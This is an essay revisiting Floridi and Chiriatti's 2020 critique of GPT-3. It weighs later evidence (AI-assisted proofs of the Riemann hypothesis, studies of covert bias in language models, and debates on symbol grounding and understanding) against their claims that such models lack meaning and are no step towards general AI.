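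A proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns where the zeta function equals zero, which is closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers. An unreleased version of Claude had tried and failed to prove it in August, though Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reports that the model improved a longstanding partial result. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released the full proof on November 20. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, credits it to Alpöge and Claude and puts its length at about 17 million lines of Lean.

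The next day, people who maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified the proof. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), dozens of people compiled the code, two independent tools confirmed that it proves the library's own statement of the hypothesis, and several checkers written in different programming languages accepted the proof.

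People contributed a good deal to both results. OpenAI's agents built on a strategy that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed over several years, and Alpöge guided Claude through months of repeated attempts. But human guidance can't explain all of the 2026 results. The journalist Konstantin Kakaes contrasts Alpöge's work with the 377 results that OpenAI released in October, most of which came from a single prompt (report summarised in Torres 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*).

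Some philosophers think the machines have still not done what mathematicians do. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that a proof should be intelligible to people and give them insight. The Riemann proof does badly by that measure so far. Rubinstein's guide to it runs to 265 pages and rests on thirteen statements that it doesn't prove. An earlier AI proof, of a weaker "quasi-Riemann" hypothesis, fared better, and human experts had unpacked it by October, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026). De Toffoli and Duede's objection concerns what people gain from a proof and gives no reason to doubt that the machine got the mathematics right.

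This weakens Floridi and Chiriatti's explanation of the failed sum. Today's models still generate text from probabilities, so relying on statistical patterns can't be what prevents a machine from subtracting 40000 from 100000. Defenders of the paper can fairly reply that the 2026 systems have a great deal that GPT-3 didn't, including reinforcement learning, long written reasoning and automatic proof checkers. That is a good reason not to credit GPT-3 with abilities it lacked. But it also means that GPT-3 failed because it was missing things engineers could add, not because its method was statistical. Floridi and Chiriatti could accept all of this and still deny that the new systems are intelligent, since they never claimed that solving problems requires intelligence.

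### Who was speaking in the ethics test

Blunt objects that GPT-3 did not state a view about black people in the ethics test. The prompt again ended in a stray quotation mark, and GPT-3 continued it with what reads like a police or newspaper interview with a racist man. A reporter who quotes such a man does not endorse his words. Blunt adds that the same text might legitimately appear in a news story about a public figure.

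Blunt also asked GPT-2 the question four times. Two of the replies were clearly in the voice of a black person, and a third praised black people who take pride in themselves. The voice can evidently change from one run to the next.

Blunt doesn't deny that GPT-3 was biased, and says it could produce vile material without encouragement from the user. Blunt objects only that this output is poor evidence of bias. Better evidence requires comparing many outputs across groups, and Brown and colleagues had also published some of that.

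They gave GPT-3 openings such as "The detective was a" for 388 occupations and compared the probabilities of male and female words coming next. Male words were more likely for 83% of the occupations. To measure the size of the lean, they averaged this quantity over all occupations:

log [ P(female word) / P(male word) ]

The average was −1.11, where zero would mean no overall lean toward male or female words. If the logarithm is natural, a female word was typically about a third as likely as a male one. With openings such as "The competent detective was a", the average fell to −2.14, or about an eighth as likely. With "incompetent" it was −1.15, almost the same as with no adjective.

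For race, Brown and colleagues generated 800 continuations for each of several prompts, such as "The Black man was very", and scored how positive or negative the accompanying words were. They repeated this with seven models of different sizes. "Black" had the lowest score in five models, and "Asian" had the highest in three. In a similar test on religion, words such as "violent" and "terrorism" appeared more often with Islam than with other faiths.

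Blunt's point about who is speaking does not affect these results, because the prompts differ only in the group or occupation they name. Brown and colleagues point out a different weakness in the race scores. A passage about slavery contains many negative words without being hostile to black people, and the scoring method doesn't distinguish negative words from hostility.

### Polite answers and biased judgements

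Instruction tuning changed what models say about race more than it changed these associations. When Ouyang and colleagues tested InstructGPT in 2022, they found that it produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when the prompt asked it to be respectful. Without that request the advantage disappeared, and when they asked for toxic text, InstructGPT's was more toxic than GPT-3's because it was better at following instructions. They found no significant improvement on two standard tests of bias, one of which measures how a model links pronouns to occupations.

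Later models rarely produce openly racist text when asked for an opinion of a group, so researchers have turned to indirect tests. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, used a method from research on human attitudes to speech. In prompts that never mentioned race, they showed models the same content in African American English and in standard American English and asked them to describe the speaker.

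When asked directly about Black people, the newer models mostly chose favourable adjectives. They chose much worse adjectives for speakers of African American English and matched those speakers with less prestigious jobs. In invented murder trials where the only evidence was something the defendant had said, the models chose the death penalty about 28% of the time for speakers of African American English and about 23% of the time for other defendants. Training on human feedback had improved the answers to direct questions but left the hidden associations in place.

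Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, found the same split with a different design. They adapted a psychological test in which people pair words with social groups, and gave it to eight models that had been trained to avoid prejudice. Across 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health, they found widespread bias in models that seemed unbiased when asked directly. They also asked the models to make decisions. GPT-4, for instance, was more likely to recommend candidates with African, Asian, Hispanic or Arabic names for clerical work and those with white-sounding names for supervisory jobs.

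Such prompts make the model choose between two people, which can bring out a small preference that might not matter if it assessed each person alone. The harm from the bias therefore depends on how an employer or a court uses the model. But both studies show that a model can stop making racist remarks and still make biased judgements. Floridi and Chiriatti's prompt could detect only the remarks, so a polite answer to it today would be weak evidence that the model's judgements are unbiased.

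Floridi and Chiriatti also told anyone seeking ethical advice from GPT-3 to rely on their own moral compass, although the prompt they had tested asked for an opinion, not advice. Dillion, Mondal and colleagues (2025) tested advice in *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*. They had GPT-4o answer dilemmas from "The Ethicist", a *New York Times* advice column, and asked Americans to rate its replies and the columnist's. The raters found GPT-4o's advice slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct.

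These ratings measure how good the advice seemed, and a fluent, considerate tone may have raised some of them. They also can't rule out the kind of bias that Hofmann and Bai found, because a reader who sees one reply to one letter can't tell whether the model would have answered differently if the writer had used another dialect or signed another name.

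## Whether language models have syntax without semantics

Now that language models answer plain questions and do sums, the claim that they handle words without understanding them needs an argument from how they work. Floridi and Chiriatti never set one out in full, but their remarks fit this one:

1. A language model learns only statistical associations between words.
2. Such associations are a matter of syntax, the form and arrangement of symbols.
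3. Syntax alone never yields meaning.
4. So a language model understands nothing.

The idea that syntax never yields meaning comes from the philosopher John Searle. In 1980 he imagined a man who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with a rulebook. People pass in questions in Chinese, and the man looks up the shapes in the rulebook and passes out the shapes it prescribes. To people outside, the answers seem to come from someone who knows Chinese, but the man understands none of it. Searle concluded that running a program, which also means handling shapes by rule, is not enough for understanding. Critics replied that the man is only part of the room, and the whole room might understand Chinese even if he doesn't. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook and still know no Chinese.

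In Searle's story, the rulebook already exists. A language model has to extract its rules from text, so it matters what those rules capture.

### What predicting text requires

"Statistical" is a fair description of how a model is trained, but it is less clear whether the model learns only associations between words. Critics writing in *Minds and Machines* in 2022 point out that GPT-3 could not have stored the odds of every possible sequence, because there are far too many. It had to compress them, and compression works by finding regularities.

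Some of these regularities are grammatical, but others concern content. A prompt that mentions a mysterious murder makes a detective story more likely. The critics' best example is translation, which GPT-3 probably learned from texts that exist in several languages, such as European Union legislation and many Wikipedia articles. An Italian sentence and its English translation may share almost no words but have the same meaning, so a model that links them has learned something about meaning, at least in a practical sense.

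The philosopher Jaroslav Peregrin argued in 2021 that the line between syntax and semantics is now too blurred to help describe what AI systems can do. The 2022 critics agreed. They accepted that GPT-3 has no semantics if semantics is defined in terms of mental states or intentions. But one can't predict from this which tasks GPT-3 will fail, and Floridi and Chiriatti had offered the shoe question as evidence that GPT-3 lacks semantics.

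### Looking inside the models

Researchers have also looked for such regularities more directly. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) collects several of these studies, including one by Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick that used GPT-3. Patel and Pavlick gave the model some colour names with their RGB codes, the three numbers a screen uses to mix a colour, and then asked for the codes of other colours. GPT-3 did well, though it may have memorised some of the codes, since many web pages list them.

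GPT-3 is less likely to have relied on memory in their other test. They showed it small grids made of text characters, with a few examples of how words such as "left" or "north" matched the position of a marked character. GPT-3 could then apply related words to new grids, even when the researchers had rotated the whole layout, but smaller models could not.

In a 2025 study, Anthropic researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Many of the same internal features for smallness and oppositeness were active in all three languages, while other features determined the language of the answer. When the researchers replaced the features for "small" with ones for "hot", the model answered with the word for "cold" in each language.

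The three words for "small" look nothing alike, so "associations between words" is a poor description of this. But the feature might only mark a position in a network of words that isn't connected to anything outside it, so the finding doesn't show that the feature is about small things in the world.

### Whether text is enough

Stevan Harnad named this difficulty the symbol grounding problem in 1990. His example was someone who tries to learn Chinese from a Chinese-Chinese dictionary alone. Every definition leads to more Chinese words, never to the things they refer to, such as a horse or a tree.

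In *Climbing towards NLU*, Bender and Koller (2020) applied the problem to language models. They define meaning as the relation between an expression and what a speaker intends to convey with it, and understanding as recovering that intention. Intentions concern things outside language, which a model trained only on text has no access to. They argue that such a model therefore cannot learn meaning, however much text it gets.

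In Bender and Koller's thought experiment, two people stranded on separate islands exchange messages through an undersea cable. A clever octopus taps the cable, learns to predict one person's replies, and eventually takes that person's place. It manages small talk well enough. Then a bear attacks the other islander, who asks how to make a weapon out of sticks. The octopus has never come across a bear or a stick and can't help. Bender and Koller gave GPT-2 a similar plea, and it continued, "You're not going to get away with this!"

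GPT-2's reply has the same weakness as GPT-3's scene about the shoe, because GPT-2 was only continuing a text. A current chatbot gives usable advice about bears, but Bender and Koller could fairly answer that it is no longer the kind of system they described. Their argument covers models trained only to predict strings, and instruction tuning adds people's judgements of which answers are good.

In *Meaning without reference in large language models*, Piantadosi and Hill (2022) reject the assumption that meaning depends on contact with objects. People understand "justice", though there is nothing to point at. A postage stamp could be made of glass or be larger than a house. It is a stamp because you pay for it and attach it to a letter so that someone will deliver the letter. On this view, known as conceptual role theory, a word gets its meaning mainly from its relations to other concepts.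 Text contains much evidence about those relations because people who had the concepts wrote it. The octopus doesn't know what a coconut looks like, but it has part of the concept, just as people had part of the concept of water before they knew it was H₂O.

If they are right, determining whether a model has meanings requires examining how its internal states relate to each other, not just how it was trained. This directly challenges Floridi and Chiriatti, who based their argument on the training method.

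Coelho Mollo and Millière object that many different networks of concepts could be equally coherent, so coherence alone can't make one of them about our world. They think causes and history connect a network to the world. Certain neurons in the visual cortex represent edges because evolution selected them for responding to edges, which is also why they can get an edge wrong. They argue that training on human feedback can give a language model's internal states a similar function. People who know the world reward some answers over others, and the internal states acquire the function of tracking what those answers are about. On this account, a model doesn't need a camera or a body to be grounded, and having them wouldn't guarantee grounding.

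They don't claim that a grounded model understands anything. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) raises the question of how much grounding matters in that case. It matters a good deal to the argument from syntax, which is that models lack understanding because their symbols lack meaning.

Reto Gubelmann argued in 2024 that the grounding problem doesn't apply to language models. According to *Pragmatics beyond humans* (2025), he starts from the norms that govern how people use words, not from a link between word and object. Those norms leave traces in text, from which a model can in principle learn them.

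Specialists remain divided. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that roughly half of the language-processing researchers who replied to a 2022 survey thought a model could learn to understand language in some meaningful way from text alone.

### Floridi's defence: models "circumvent" grounding

Floridi defended his position most fully in December 2025, in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, written with Jia and Tohmé. They accept that models produce a great deal of accurate text, but argue that models "circumvent" the grounding problem rather than solve it. People tie words to the world by perceiving it, acting in it and holding each other to account for what they say, and models draw on text in which people have already done this.

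The paper compares two routes from a question to a set of propositions, which are claims that can be true or false. Suppose Alice wants to know the main inputs for photosynthesis. On the human route, she consults reliable texts, interprets them and concludes that the inputs are light, carbon dioxide and water. On the machine route, she types a prompt, software splits it into fragments, and a trained model produces more fragments. Alice then reads the result as a claim about plants. Until she does, the output is only a string of characters, so the user supplies the meaning.

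The machine route succeeds if every proposition it yields also belongs to the human route's set. With h standing for Alice's situation, the condition is:

P_AI(h) ⊆ P_human(h)

The answer "light and carbon dioxide" passes, although it leaves out water. The answer "light, carbon dioxide and soil" fails, and the paper counts it as a hallucination. A refusal to answer always passes because it contains no propositions.

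The formula can't show that models lack meaning, because Floridi and colleagues assume from the start that humans and models differ in this way. In the paper's diagram, an arrow for experience connects humans to the world, and the model has no such arrow. The condition also works best for questions that people have already answered in writing. No text contained a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem before AI agents found one in September 2026. Either an ideal reader could have derived the proof from existing texts, which requires a very broad reading of the human route, or the condition counts a correct answer as a hallucination.

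The case therefore depends on the replies to rival views. Floridi and colleagues agree with Piantadosi and Hill that a model's internal states are systematically related, but they call these relations "shadows" of meaningful language, because human concepts get their roles from bodily experience and social practice. They reply to Coelho Mollo and Millière that any link between a model's states and the world comes through text written by people who had their own links to the world. They answer Gubelmann that people use models within their practices, but a model can't take part in those practices because it makes no commitments and nobody can hold it responsible.

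Floridi and colleagues treat evidence from inside models in the same way. They discuss 2025 experiments by Wu and colleagues, which found that models learn to connect words with descriptions or pictures of a scene, beyond what the words' co-occurrence would predict. Disabling some of the components that make this connection worsened the models' predictions. Floridi and colleagues respond that a picture is another human representation, not the world itself.

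An obvious objection is that people also learn a great deal from words alone. Nobody alive has met the mathematician Peano, but we can refer to him because we belong to a community that has kept using his name. *Agentic Large Language Models* reports an argument by Mandelkern and Linzen that models may be able to refer to things in much the same way. Guy Dove similarly thinks that human memory for meanings is only partly grounded in the senses and movement. Floridi and colleagues reply that people who think about remote or abstract things still have an embodied foundation, which models lack.

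This reply is plausible for people, but it makes a large concession, which is that a particular word can be meaningful to someone who is connected to the thing only through other people's words. It rules out only a system whose words are all like this. A robot with cameras and hands would seem to have the missing foundation, yet Floridi and colleagues say that current robots don't qualify either, because they merely process sensor data. But brains also process signals from eyes and ears, so the difference must lie in experience itself, and the paper does contrast "representational" systems with "experiential" ones. The argument is then about whether a machine has experiences, rather than about syntax, and neither the machine's answers nor the features inside it have settled that question.

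### How the two authors' views developed

Floridi has not changed his mind about understanding since 2020, but he now describes the models differently. In his 2023 editorial, he found the label "stochastic parrots" only partly apt, because the models combine what they have learned into new text. He preferred to call them agents. Unlike a sea wave, which affects the world but can't learn to do so better, ChatGPT could improve its behaviour through feedback, in his view without any intelligence. In a 2025 paper with Jia and Tohmé, he suggested that language models may be a new kind of "stochastic agents", though not a kind that can ground symbols.

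In another paper from December 2025, *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, Floridi, Morley and colleagues compare the models' output with abduction, which is inference from an effect to a likely cause. Someone who sees a wet lawn and concludes that it rained is reasoning this way. Asked why a car won't start on a cold morning, a model may mention a weak battery and thick oil and then settle on the battery. In their view, the model reproduces the pattern of explanations that people have written without weighing anything, so it has a "stochastic core" and only the appearance of abduction.

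Floridi and colleagues concede more than the 2020 paper did, accepting that models can recombine known pieces in new ways. They also consider the objection that models sometimes beat people on reasoning tests. They reply that the training data may have contained similar problems, and that a model may fail on a puzzle with an unfamiliar twist where a person would adapt.

That reply was reasonable for the tests they had in mind, but it works badly for the research problems that AI systems solved in 2026, which had no published solutions to imitate. The paper's statement that a language model "proves nothing" held up for less than a year. Floridi and colleagues hold that needing other software to check its output only confirms a model's limits, but a proof checker only checks a proof that the model has already found.

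They also write that each new GPT has added nothing extraordinary "apart from scale and the breadth of training data". This is hard to reconcile with Floridi's own editorial, where he attributed ChatGPT's leap over GPT-3 to reinforcement learning.

Chiriatti has been more interested in what the machines do to people, but in *Artificial unconsciousness*, an essay for the translation company Translated, he follows Searle in holding that a machine without consciousness can't be intelligent. He writes that the machine "at most" transduces, turning one set of symbols into another and ignoring what they mean. He also gives a reason that Searle didn't need, which is that meaning rests on shared experience that people never write down, so machines have no data to learn it from. This is an empirical claim, and models' success with common-sense questions counts against it, since much of what people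 leave unstated has evidently left traces in what they do write.

The essay's main proposal is "System 0". The psychologist Daniel Kahneman distinguished fast, intuitive thinking (System 1) from slow, deliberate thinking (System 2). Chiriatti places System 0 before both, and it consists of any software that comes between people and reality and shows them a particular version of it. System 1 reacts to that version, and System 2 may never question it. This worry doesn't depend on Searle's argument, because software can filter what people see without understanding it.

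By November 2025 Chiriatti was chief technology and innovation officer at Lenovo Italy. In an interview in Start Magazine's *L'era delle macchine pensanti* (2025), he described the "Super Agents" that Lenovo was developing to coordinate several specialised AI agents. He said that such agents understand language, perceive, decide and act. He and Floridi had warned against such words in their 2020 essay, where they denied that machines understand and put machines' "decisions" in quotation marks. He may not have changed his mind, since he was promoting his employer's products and still called AI a tool that human intent should guide.

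### General AI and the "science fiction" claim

In his 2023 editorial, Floridi repeated that language models are "not a step towards any sci-fi AI". If general AI depends on what a system can do, there is a serious case in 2026 that it already exists. In 2020 Chalmers saw hints of general intelligence in the range of things GPT-3 could do. Systems built on language models have since passed for human in conversation, given advice that readers rated slightly above a newspaper ethicist's, and proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for generations. No single person can do all of this, so a few remaining weaknesses wouldn't obviously disqualify these systems from counting as general AI.

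One reply is that no single system did all of this either. The Navier-Stokes proof took thousands of agents, and a mathematician guided the work on the Riemann hypothesis for months. This is a good reason not to credit any one chatbot with the whole list, though human experts also rely on colleagues and tools.

Chiriatti also argues that AI remains far from human intelligence because it does not choose its own goals and has not learned how to learn. The point about learning is stronger than the one about goals, since a system could lack goals of its own and still match people at most intellectual tasks. GPT-3 could pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt, but this did not change its parameters, so it retained nothing from the examples once the prompt was gone.

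Floridi, Morley and colleagues stress that language models are unreliable. They cite tests in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 often accepted fallacious arguments unless the researchers told them to be critical. Those models are now old, so the tests are weak evidence about current ones.

Because Floridi separates success from intelligence, he and his opponents could agree about everything the machines can do and differ only over whether to call it "intelligence". Nothing since 2020 has refuted Floridi and Chiriatti's verdict if they meant that GPT-3 was not the beginning of a mind that understands. But if they were predicting that this line of engineering would not lead to broad human-level ability, the prediction looks wrong. Floridi's later work makes it harder to defend the prediction by saying that today's systems belong to a different line, because in December 2025 he and his co-authors insisted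 that GPT-5.1 was still a token-completion model, like every GPT before it, and that its "reasoning" was a feature built on the same mechanism.
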